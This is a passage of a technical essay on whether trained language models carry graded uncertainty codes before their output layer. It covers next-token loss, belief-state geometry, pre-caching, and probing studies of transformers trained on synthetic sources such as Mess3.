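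Losing 95–99% of the norm doesn't mean losing the same share of useful information. In the Llama model, the component for the token that occurred kept its sign, and all the measured models had learned to predict text. But the artificial language shows that training can fail to find a solution that the architecture can represent, so we can't reliably infer what a trained network computes from the best possible output.

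### What earlier layers must preserve

Once a model has computed a layer at every position, the rest of the computation depends only on those activations. If two contexts produced identical activations at every position in layer 10, they would get identical predictions. An optimal network therefore can't merge two contexts at any layer if their true next-token distributions differ. Predicting the next token doesn't require the network to keep contexts separate when those distributions are the same.

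This requirement is easy to meet. Suppose one text cites official minutes for the location of the signing, and another cites a rumour. In the first layer, the two texts differ only in their words. The network has to turn this into a difference in log-odds by the final vector, but the loss does not specify which layer should do this or what form the information should take before then. The information can even stay at the position of the word "minutes" until a late layer brings it to the current position through attention, the operation by which one position reads from earlier ones.

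The last matrix can only scale and add, so earlier layers have to meet a stricter condition: they must supply features from which scaling and adding can produce the log-probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example where this fails. A number x lies anywhere between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other, and the two classes are equally common. The correct probability of the second class is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression, which is a softmax applied directly to x, makes the log-odds a straight line, so it can't reproduce these steps and is badly calibrated even though it minimises cross-entropy.

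An earlier layer could solve the problem by indicating which of the three intervals contains x. The last matrix would then assign each interval a log-odds value (a very large one for the certain cases). These indicators are definite labels, so this solution fits the view that only the output needs to represent uncertainty.

### A network that looks everything up

The best case for that view is a network that has memorised every context. It has one hidden unit per context, which is 1 in that context and 0 in all others. The unit's outgoing weights are the log-probabilities of the tokens that could follow, such as −0.36 for "Paris" and −1.20 for "Brussels". The network's loss equals the entropy of the text, the minimum possible.

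If a network memorises each context with its own hidden unit, nothing in its hidden layer varies with uncertainty. A context followed by a coin flip and a context with an almost certain continuation each activate one unit to the same strength, and the weights hold all the probabilities. If the final vector h is too narrow to hold a separate entry for every context, the memorising units can produce a suitable h in the last layer, which gives the same probabilities up to the rank limit. Low cross-entropy therefore doesn't logically require an uncertainty code before the final vector.

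A linear probe could still read uncertainty from this network by assigning each unit the entropy of its context. The probe would be perfect on the contexts used to fit it but useless on others, because each new context has its own unit. Uncertainty would then be decodable, but the network would have no code for it in the sense used here. A probe that succeeds on contexts unlike those used to fit it is therefore evidence against pure lookup.

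Lookup also takes a very large number of parameters. An n-gram model, which stores counts for short sequences of words, is close to a lookup network. Yang and colleagues point out that such a model can match any distribution but needs a parameter for every pair of context and token. With 50,000 tokens and contexts of three tokens, that comes to about 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters.

Limited data is a further difficulty. If a context occurs once in the training text, a separate entry for it can be fitted only to the one token that followed. Minimising the training loss pushes that token's probability towards 100%, which can make predictions on new text very poor. To give a token a probability of 70% after an unfamiliar passage, the network has to use what it learned from other passages. Sokoloski and colleagues similarly point out that, when modelling neurons, fitting a separate model to each stimulus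 is inefficient if data are limited and responses to different stimuli share structure.

A real language model must therefore generalise, but it might do so by combining many definite features instead of looking up whole contexts. So ruling out pure lookup does not show that intermediate layers carry graded uncertainty.

### One cue of varying reliability

Suppose "Paris" and "Brussels" are equally likely, and the text contains one cue that names one of them. The cue is equally likely to come from official minutes, which are right 90% of the time, or from a rumour, which is right 60% of the time.

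If an intermediate layer passes on both the city and the source, the model can give the named city 90% when the source is the minutes and 60% when it is a rumour. Its average loss is 0.325 nats in the first case and 0.673 in the second, or 0.499 overall. If the layer passes on only the named city as its best guess, later layers can't distinguish the two cases. The model then does best by giving that city 75% every time, which raises the average loss to 0.562 nats. The difference of 0.063 nats is the information that the source provides about the next token once the named city is known.

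Accuracy doesn't reveal the missing information, because both models give the named city the highest probability and are right 75% of the time. Calibration doesn't reveal it either, because the second model is perfectly calibrated. It always assigns 75% to the named city, which is correct in 75% of cases. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its output probability alone can lower its expected loss. Here such an adjustment could only replace 75% with another constant, which would raise the expected loss and could not restore the source that an earlier layer discarded.

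Cross-entropy penalises a layer for losing information about reliability, even when the output stays calibrated. But the layer needn't store that information as a probability, because a label such as "minutes" or "rumour" would be enough.

### Combining two cues

If there is a second cue of the same kind, and it is right or wrong independently of the first, the log-odds add, as in the earlier example with three passages. A cue from the minutes contributes ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of the city it names, and a rumour contributes ln 1.5, or 0.41.

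| Cues | Combined log-odds | Correct probability | Best probability from the two guesses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues from minutes, agreeing | 4.39 | 98.8% | 90% |
| Minutes and rumour, agreeing | 2.60 | 93.1% | 90% |
| Two rumours, agreeing | 0.81 | 69.2% | 90% |
| Minutes against rumour | 1.79 | 85.7% for the city in the minutes | 50% |
| Two cues of the same kind, disagreeing | 0 | 50% | 50% |

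A model that uses only the two guesses is again perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is now 0.463 nats, against 0.367 for the best model, so the gap has grown from 0.063 to 0.096. The guesses alone are especially misleading when the minutes contradict a rumour, because the model then has no basis for giving the minutes more weight.

Some evidence suggests that brains add log-odds in this way. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes an experiment in which a monkey saw four shapes in sequence and then chose between two targets. Each shape had a fixed log-likelihood ratio, and the sum of the four determined the chance of reward for each target. The firing rates of the recorded neurons varied linearly with that sum. The result is correlational, but it is an example of a graded quantity that exists before the choice.

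The sum over cues has to be graded in a language model too, but it might not exist before the logits. When the answer is the next token, the last matrix can do the addition from a plain label for each cue, even with ten cues, so addition alone doesn't force intermediate layers to represent uncertainty in graded form. Those layers would need graded features if the cues' reliability varied continuously instead of falling into a few types.

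The last matrix can no longer do all the work when the cues concern something that affects the next token indirectly. Suppose the same cues indicate where a meeting took place, and the text continues "The hotel staff spoke". Say the next token is "French" 99% of the time if the city is Paris, and 60% of the time if it is Brussels, with "Dutch" as the only alternative. If w is the probability that the city is Paris, the correct probability of "French" is

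0.99w + 0.60(1 − w)

When two equally reliable cues disagree, w is 50% and the answer is 79.5%. A network that instead averaged the two sets of logits would get (4.60 + 0.41) / 2, or about 2.50, which corresponds to 92.4%. That mistake would add 0.084 nats to the average loss.

The correct calculation averages probabilities, so it needs a nonlinear step before the last matrix. Yang and colleagues point out that in their model, averaging several final vectors before the softmax gives another ordinary softmax, whereas averaging the resulting probabilities does not. Similarly, according to *Inference by Reparameterization in Neural Population Codes*, linear population codes need nonlinear operations to sum over the possible values of an unknown variable.

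To calculate w, the network has to combine the evidence about the city into summed log-odds, or something equivalent, before the nonlinear step. A network could instead memorise the right answer for every combination of labels, but each cue can name either city and come from either source, so ten cues have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. A running sum summarises any of these combinations in a single number.

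This is the strongest mathematical reason to expect a graded uncertainty code before the final vector. It applies only if there are too many combinations of evidence to memorise and a rougher approximation would increase the loss enough to matter. It determines the order of the steps but not which layers carry them out. A 40-layer model could keep its evidence as separate labels through layer 38 and combine it in the last two layers, unless combining it sooner improved predictions of later tokens.

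## How the loss on later tokens shapes earlier activations

In the hotel example, a network could wait until its last two layers to combine the evidence if "French" were the only word it had to predict. But the city also affects the street names, prices and politicians that come up later in the text. Training adds up the loss at every position, and the network uses activations from earlier positions to make later predictions. The loss on a later token can therefore change what the network computes at an earlier position.

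### Two texts with the same next-token probabilities

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, producing sequences such as 010011010. Suppose an observer starts reading at an unknown point in this cycle.

After "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. The two tokens must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, since any other neighbouring pair either begins with the fixed 1 or ends with the fixed 0. After "10", two explanations are equally likely. If the 1 is fixed and the 0 is the random bit, the fixed 0 comes next. If the 1 is the random bit and the 0 is fixed, the fixed 1 comes next.

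An optimal model gives 0 a probability of 50% after both "01" and "10", but for different reasons. After "01", the observer knows the state of the source, but the next token is random. After "10", the state determines the next token, but the observer doesn't know the state. This difference affects the prediction one token later. If the next token is 0, the texts become "010" and "100", and the first must continue with 0 and the second with 1.

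The observer's belief state lists the probabilities of the source's three states: about to emit the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief state after token x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the probabilities start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), reading a 1 changes them to (1/3, 0, 2/3), and then reading a 0 changes them to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

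Suppose a network couldn't distinguish "01" from "10". Its loss on the third token would still be at the minimum. On the fourth, it would have to predict 50% where the correct probabilities are 0% and 100%, or 75% where they are 100% and 50%, and its average loss would be 0.45 nats above the minimum. The softmax output at the second token doesn't show this problem.

### What a recurrent predictor must keep

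A sufficient statistic for prediction is a summary of the past that gives the same probabilities for the future as the whole past does. The belief state is one, because the source's future depends on its past only through its current state. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state more broadly, as any vector from which one could sample complete continuations with the right probabilities.

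In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) construct the smallest such summary. They first group all pasts that give the same distribution for the next token, then split the groups by the distribution of the next two tokens, then three, and so on. "01" and "10" share a group at the first step but separate at the second, because "00" can follow "01" but not "10". The groups that remain in the limit are the causal states. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states, apart from cases with zero probability.

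The loss at each position measures the prediction of only one token, so next-token training does not directly require a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the entire future. However, *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* shows that a summary is sufficient for the entire future if it is sufficient for the next token and can be updated from its old value and the new token alone. A recurrent network updates its state in this way, so the result applies to its state.

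The reason is that the state determines the probabilities of the next token. The state and that token together determine the next state, which determines the probabilities of the token after that. If a recurrent network had the same state after "01" and "10", it would also have the same state after "010" and "100", and would give the wrong next-token probabilities after at least one of them. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) extends the result from discrete tokens and states to a class of spaces that includes continuous vectors, such as a network's activations.

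This requirement doesn't by itself call for an uncertainty code. In the 0, 1, random source, only seven belief states occur, and the observer knows the state for certain after three tokens at most. A recurrent network could give each of the seven its own hidden unit, as the lookup network does with contexts. But Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a process can have infinitely many causal states, even a continuum. A network with a fixed number of units can't give each of those its own label, so part of its hidden state would have to vary by degrees.

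### Why a transformer has more freedom

A transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead of relying on a single state that it updates. When it reads the third token of "010", it can attend to the first two positions, where the lowest layers still contain the original tokens. It can then work out the position in the cycle from scratch, regardless of what it inferred one token earlier.

Hu and colleagues prove that an optimal next-token predictor needn't have a belief state in its final vector, the input to the output head. Their counterexample is a source that produces ACA half the time and BCB the other half. The minimum loss is one bit on the first token and zero on the others, because the first token determines them. The next token after either A or B is always C, so the final vector can be the same in both cases, (−1, 1) in their construction. After AC the vector is (1, −1), which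 the output head maps to A, and after BC it is (1, 1), which the head maps to B. Every prediction is optimal, but (−1, 1) doesn't indicate whether the sequence will end in A or B.

A model trained to predict several tokens at once can still lose information about how they relate if it predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues use the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which D means the next two letters match and S means they differ. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is A half the time, so a model that predicts them separately can use the same vector after D and S and lose the information about whether the letters match.

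Shai and colleagues acknowledge that what the result for recurrent networks implies for transformers is much less obvious. They hypothesize that an optimal transformer must still hold all the information relevant to the future at each position, somewhere across its layers. Lengthening the first counterexample to ACDA and BCDB shows that this isn't logically necessary. At the position of C, the network can predict D without the first letter. At the position of D, it can read that letter directly from the first position, so the position of C never has to contain it. The hypothesis is thus about what training tends to produce, and Shai and colleagues did find belief states in transformers they trained on simple sources.

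Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, restore the recurrent constraint by changing the training objective. They train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final vector from the current one and the token that comes next. The objective becomes

L = L_next-token + λ₁ L_next-vector + λ₂ L_KL

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second penalises the distance between the predicted vector and the real one, and the third penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token probabilities that the two vectors give. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the added terms. In the example of ACA and BCB, a transformer that used one vector after A and B would now be penalised, because the extra network would receive the same vector and the same token C in both cases but would have to predict two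 different vectors.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if next-token prediction and next-vector prediction are both perfect, the final vector must be a belief state. The argument is the same as for recurrent networks, with the extra network that predicts the next vector serving as the update rule. They think ordinary training doesn't guarantee this result because attention can look back at earlier positions, so the model doesn't need to compress the past at every position. After training, the transformer generates text without the extra network.

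### Training without signals from later tokens

A transformer may look back and recompute what it needs, but that takes layers, which preparing something at an earlier position can save. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call it pre-caching when a model computes something at one position because later positions will use it, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones, so the model leaves useful information behind without any pressure to do so.

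To separate the two, they introduced myopic training. The model still reads earlier positions, but the gradient from the loss at one position doesn't flow back to them. If the myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have been useful.

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which computing values early helps with later targets. Each position receives a random number x, and its target is either x itself or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A network can compute each sine at the position where its x arrives, even though the target there never includes that sine, or it can compute all ten at once at a later position. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned the first method, and a linear probe could read sin(10x) after the first layer. When 30% of the targets were sums, their normalised loss was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic models. A model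 that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Another model, which read the ordinary model's earlier activations but was trained only on the current token's loss, improved that loss by only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy on the current token to help later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 leaves for later positions. In the Pythia family, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although those runs started from pretrained models.

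The loss on later tokens also doesn't always provide a useful training signal for earlier activations. Hu and colleagues trained transformers to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from one centre and the model has to choose the arm that ends at a given goal. Every step after the first is easy, because each node has only one way onward and training supplies the correct path up to that point. Once a model learns to follow an arm, the later steps produce almost no loss, so they provide little training signal for planning the first step. Ordinary models chose among the arms at random.

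### Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal more finely. They choose one residual stream vector, at position i and layer k, and ask how each part of the gradient affects it. They use a stop-gradient, which leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats the chosen vector as a constant in the backward pass, so no gradient flows back through it.

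Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and L_j^sg the same loss with a stop-gradient at the chosen vector. The three components are

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_{j≠i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

The direct component is the part of the signal from the immediate next token that passes through the chosen vector. The pre-cached component is the part that reaches the vector through attention from predictions at later positions. The shared component bypasses the vector. It can still shape the vector because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training on the loss at position 50 changes the weights so that they compute some feature there, they will tend to compute it at position 5 too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. The three components add up to the full gradient by construction.

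The effect of later tokens' loss on a vector depends on the vector's layer. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below at earlier positions. No later position reads the final vector, so its pre-cached component is zero. In a 40-layer model, a later position can use layer 39's output only in its own layer 40. For later positions to use a belief about the city in further computation, the model has to form that belief in an intermediate layer. This gives a reason to expect some uncertainty codes before the final vector, which the loss on a single token doesn't give.

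### Games and toy tasks

Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it. They tested how such features arise in two toy tasks. Each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten output tokens. In Majority, the outputs come from the most frequent tokens in the first half. In Conditioned Majority, the outputs come from the tokens that most often followed "A". No feature can help predict the random tokens, so the features that solve the tasks are useless at those positions.

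The researchers trained two-layer transformers with and without pre-caching, and with and without circuit sharing. They removed pre-caching with Wu and colleagues' myopic method and blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. They probed the first half for the most frequent token so far in the Majority task, and for whether the preceding token was "A" in the Conditioned Majority task. The probes did worst when both mechanisms were missing, and restoring either one helped.

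All versions solved Majority, with at least 96% accuracy on the first output token. In Conditioned Majority, the models with pre-caching reached at least 99% and the myopic ones 76%. To solve this task, one layer must mark the tokens that follow "A" and the next layer must count them. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't train the first layer to make them.

The third test used OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move lists from random Othello games. The legal moves depend on the whole board, but flipping one piece often leaves the set of legal moves unchanged. Rofin and colleagues counted a square as useful if flipping its piece would change that set. Linear probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

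To find out why, they trained the model again with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At each step, they measured how far each component of the gradient moved the activation towards its value in the finished model. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the totals over training. A positive number means the component helped build the feature.

| Component | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
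|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct effect is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared effects are positive. Circuit sharing appears to contribute more than pre-caching, so the network represents many of these squares largely because it uses the same weights wherever they matter. The figures come from a single training run and 16 central squares, and Rofin and colleagues found the results noisy across positions.

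### Stories and a pretrained model

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss by 0.76, from 2.53 to 3.29. Wu and colleagues found a gap of only 0.12 in a bigger model, but the texts and training runs differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

They examined 21 features: ten parts of speech, ten grammatical roles, and a token's position in the original story. The grammatical features came mainly from direct learning, and probes read them about as well in myopic models as in non-myopic ones. The models saw only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer story position from the content. For this feature, the pre-cached effect was larger than the direct one in the two middle layers.

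Retraining a large model to trace its gradients would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took about 14,500 features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into many separate directions, had found at layer 15. They removed each feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their score is

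Q = (total change in the predictions of later tokens) / (change in the prediction of the next token)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures each change. A high score suggests pre-caching. The scores ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000, and features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. The score describes the neighbourhood of the finished model and can't show how a feature first arose.

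When Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict specific tokens up to five places further ahead, the maps relied less on high-scoring features. This supports the breadcrumbs account of look-ahead in Gemma. The amount of look-ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about future tokens faded quickly with distance in models of an artificial grammar but stayed comparatively high in models that had to find paths.

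### What can be inferred about uncertainty

None of the features that Rofin and colleagues defined and tested was a measure of uncertainty. In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the state of every square. In Majority, the probe was for the leading token, not the size of its lead. After seven tokens, the same token can lead with counts of 3, 2 and 2 or of 7, 0 and 0, but only in the second case is it certain to win after ten. The model has to estimate story position, but the probe measured only the estimate, not its reliability. Some of the Gemma features may track uncertainty, but the researchers classified them only by their relation to code, mathematics and text structure.

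The experiments still weaken one argument against uncertainty codes. A position's softmax output already gives the next-token probabilities, but further information about uncertainty could be useful there because the loss on later tokens also shapes that position's activations. The gradient decomposition holds whatever a feature represents, so if a later position predicts better by using a signal of uncertainty from an earlier one, the pre-cached component will strengthen that signal.

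The strength of this effect for uncertainty is unknown. It was weak for grammar and stronger for story position, but neither result carries over to uncertainty, which is a different kind of feature. The later position might also recompute the uncertainty from the original tokens, in which case no such signal would develop. Circuit sharing also makes probe results harder to interpret, because a network may compute uncertainty at many positions where nothing uses it, if the same weights are useful elsewhere.

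Rofin and colleagues' method could measure the effect directly if it were applied to a source whose correct belief states are known. The 0, 1, random source is too simple because "01" and "10" end in different tokens, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting any uncertainty. A fair test needs texts that end in the same tokens and have the same next-token probabilities but leave an observer in different belief states.

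## Transformers trained on data whose correct beliefs are known

Researchers need to know the correct belief states to test a probe for them, and ordinary prose doesn't provide these. With a synthetic source, researchers write the rules that generate the tokens, so they can use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief state after every sequence. They can also choose rules under which different belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities, which helps distinguish a code for beliefs from a code for the output.

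### A source with three hidden states

Shai and colleagues began with a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state is most likely to emit a different token, so the states can also be called A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the token that matches the resulting state 85% of the time and each of the other two tokens 7.5% of the time.

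A reader who knows these rules but not the current state starts with a belief of one third in each. The update formula from the 0, 1, random source then gives:

| Tokens so far | Belief in states A, B and C | Probability that the next token is A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0%, 7.5%, 7.5% | 67.4%, 16.3%, 16.3% |
| AA | 97.5%, 1.3%, 1.3% | 75.6%, 12.2%, 12.2% |
| AB | 35.5%, 59.3%, 5.2% | 34.8%, 50.4%, 14.8% |
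| AAB | 54.0%, 42.3%, 3.7% | 46.9%, 39.2%, 13.8% |

The best guess is state A after both A and AA, but a following B changes that guess in only one of the two cases. A reader who remembered only the best guess would treat AB and AAB alike and get at least one of them wrong.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. As sequences get longer, the points form a fractal (a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales), which a network is unlikely to produce by accident.

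Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 with the usual cross-entropy loss. Its residual stream had 64 entries, and it read up to ten tokens. They then took the final residual stream vector a for every possible input and fitted a linear regression to the correct belief b:

b ≈ Wa + c

where the matrix W and the vector c minimise the squared error. The regression found a two-dimensional plane within the 64 dimensions in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal triangle.

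A regression with 64 input variables might produce a convincing picture from unrelated data, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they fitted the regression to 20% of the transformer's inputs and tested it on the remaining 80%. The error was similar and the fractal was still there. In the other, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The targets still formed the same fractal, but the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle because the activations were no longer related to the beliefs. The fit to the unshuffled beliefs also improved as the transformer's loss fell during training.

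These controls rule out an artefact of the regression, but they don't separate beliefs from next-token probabilities. In Mess3, one is a linear function of the other. The rules above imply that

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state A)

and the same holds for B and C. Any layer from which a linear probe can read the next-token probabilities will therefore also yield the beliefs, and Shai and colleagues were probing the last vector before the output. The result isn't quite automatic, since the softmax only guarantees that log-probabilities are linear in that vector after normalisation, whereas the regression recovered the probabilities themselves. But a network that represented nothing except its own output could pass this test.

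Part of the fit may also exist before training. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained similar transformers on pairs of interacting sources, one of them built from Mess3. In one arrangement, a linear probe on the untrained network already explained at least 83% of the variance in the beliefs about each source. In Mess3, a single A token raises the belief in state A from 33% to 85%, so a probe can explain most of the variance from the latest token alone. Training raised the figure to at least 99.8%, and only that improvement is evidence of learning.

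### Different beliefs with the same next-token probabilities

The other source in the 2024 study, Random–Random–XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states. In three of them, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1: the start of the cycle, the point after a first bit of 0, and the point after a first bit of 1. Some contexts therefore end in the same tokens and have the same next-token probabilities but different correct beliefs, as a fair test requires. A reader who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can have any of 36 belief states.

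When Shai and colleagues ran the regression on this source, it failed on every layer taken separately, including the final one. It succeeded when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector.

They then checked whether next-token probabilities could explain the pattern. For each pair of belief states, they compared the distance between the network's representations with the distance between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and with the distance between the next-token distributions (R² = 0.31).

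The contrast between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the representations compared were projections that the regression had already fitted to the beliefs. If the fit is good, distances between the projections must resemble distances between the beliefs. The 0.31 then mainly reflects the source, in which beliefs and next-token probabilities are only loosely related. It matters more that a good fit was possible, because a network that kept only the next-token probabilities would have made several of the 36 belief states indistinguishable, and no regression could have separated them. However, joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, and the held-out and shuffled tests that Shai and colleagues describe were for Mess3, not this source.

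The full belief is missing from the final layer, which fits the earlier point that no later position can read that vector. That layer can lose distinctions that don't affect the next token without making the prediction worse. The full belief is also missing from each intermediate layer taken alone, which is harder to reconcile with an uncertainty code. A researcher can combine all the layers, but no component of the network receives them in that form, since attention reads one layer at a time. A later position could still gather the pieces step by step, so the combined belief may matter to the computation. The regression shows only that the belief can be decoded from the layers together, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses it to update its beliefs.

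### A transformer built by hand

Training produced a linear representation of the beliefs, but a transformer does not need one. Shai and colleagues cite a network whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts Random–Random–XOR perfectly, yet its activations do not represent the belief states linearly.

The example shows that the lowest possible cross-entropy doesn't logically require a linear belief code, even for a source where different beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities. It resembles the lookup network and the counterexample of Hu and colleagues in this respect. Shai and colleagues therefore conclude that the linear code in their own transformer is an empirical finding about what gradient descent tends to produce.

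It doesn't show that a network needs no information about the beliefs, since a nonlinear function of the activations might still recover them. It is also unclear how far the result generalises. Random–Random–XOR has only 36 belief states and a simple logical rule, so a designer can handle the cases one by one. In Mess3, new belief states keep appearing as the context grows, so a hand-built predictor that handled long Mess3 sequences perfectly without any internal graded quantity would be a much stronger counterexample.

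### How attention adds up the evidence

A regression can show what a layer contains but not how the network calculated it. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the calculation for a one-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3. The layer consists of attention followed by a small feedforward network, which processes the attention output at each position.

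After the feedforward network, the activations formed a fractal that matched the correct belief states. Between attention and the feedforward network, they formed a different fractal.

The difference comes from what attention can do. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, and the effect of each token depends on the belief that preceded it. Attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down a constrained version of the update, in which each token makes its own correction to the starting belief without regard to the others:

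constrained belief = P(state now) + Σ_s [P(state now | token at position s) − P(state now)]

For the sequence AB and the version of Mess3 above, this formula gives 51%, 63% and −14% for the three states, whereas Bayes' rule gives 36%, 59% and 5%. A probability can't be negative, so the sum isn't a belief, but it varies with the evidence. For AAB it gives 89%, 44% and −33%. State B has the highest value after AB and state A has the highest after AAB, as under Bayes' rule.

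The trained network closely followed this scheme. Attention added vectors that pointed towards the three corners of the triangle, one corner for each token. The weight on a token shrank exponentially with its distance. In one version of the source, the theory predicted that each step back would multiply the weight by 0.55, and the measured attention weights matched this prediction.

In this network, then, the sum carries graded evidence before the final vector, and the feedforward network turns that sum into beliefs. This goes against the idea that earlier stages pass on only definite labels. But the evidence isn't yet a probability distribution, so a probe for the correct beliefs at that stage would find a distorted copy. The case is also limited, because a single layer has only one intermediate stage, between attention and the feedforward network, and because the beliefs are again equivalent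 to next-token probabilities.

### Several hidden processes at once

Realistic text depends on many unknowns at once, such as the topic, the author's mood and the grammar of the current sentence. A full joint belief would need a probability for every combination. If each of five unknowns has three possible values, there are 243 combinations, and the belief has 242 free dimensions. If the unknowns are independent given the text, a reader can keep a separate belief about each one, which takes only 2 × 5 = 10 dimensions.

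Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer would learn a separate belief about each process or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five small processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had five parts. After training, it took 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. By that measure, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and a joint belief 135. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles to each other.

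When the researchers replaced some of the tokens at random, the correct beliefs about the five processes became correlated, so keeping them separate lost information. The networks still learned separate beliefs at first, compressing to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded later, and only if there was enough noise for the lost information to matter.

This is good evidence about the shape of the code but not about why the network has one. The researchers point out that the belief about each process in their sources corresponds one-to-one to the next-token probabilities for that process. The need to output those probabilities could therefore explain the small number of dimensions by itself. When the five parts of a token are independent, its log-probability is the sum of five terms, so the table of log-probabilities for 432 tokens has only about a dozen dimensions.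 Even a network that represented only next-token probabilities, and not hidden states, would need roughly that many dimensions in its final vector.

Ehrlich and colleagues also changed the activations. Their processes influence each other, with the output of one becoming the input of the next, and then back again. They prove that the correct belief still splits into one part for each process if the reader sees all the outputs and the starting states are uncorrelated. Hiding the outputs of one process removes this advantage. In one example, the correct belief then needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the activations of transformers trained on the reduced sequences also spread over more dimensions.

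For the intervention, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one process with the corresponding part from another sequence. Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities that should follow from the new belief. The edited network's prediction moved about 98% of the way from the original to that target, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions, which suggests that the readout's response to the belief is graded.

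The researchers first tried to write new beliefs into the network along the directions their probes used to read them, but this didn't work reliably. They concluded that probes sometimes pick up weak signals that match the belief but have little effect on the output. They succeeded when they used a regression that predicted activations from beliefs, although in some other processes neither method gave them effective control. So even in a small network where a probe scores above 99%, the direction it finds may not be the one the network relies on.

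Ehrlich and colleagues edited the last vector before the output, where only a normalisation step and the final matrix remain. The intervention shows that the readout uses the beliefs, but not that any later layer uses a belief formed at an intermediate layer, which is a serious limit for the present question. Testing this would require the same edit halfway through the network. Such a test seems worth making, because their probes recovered nearly all of the belief structure after two of the four layers.

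### A new problem in every sequence

A network trained on a single source could build that source's belief states into its weights. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prevented this by changing the problem in every sequence. They call these controlled tasks Bayesian wind tunnels.

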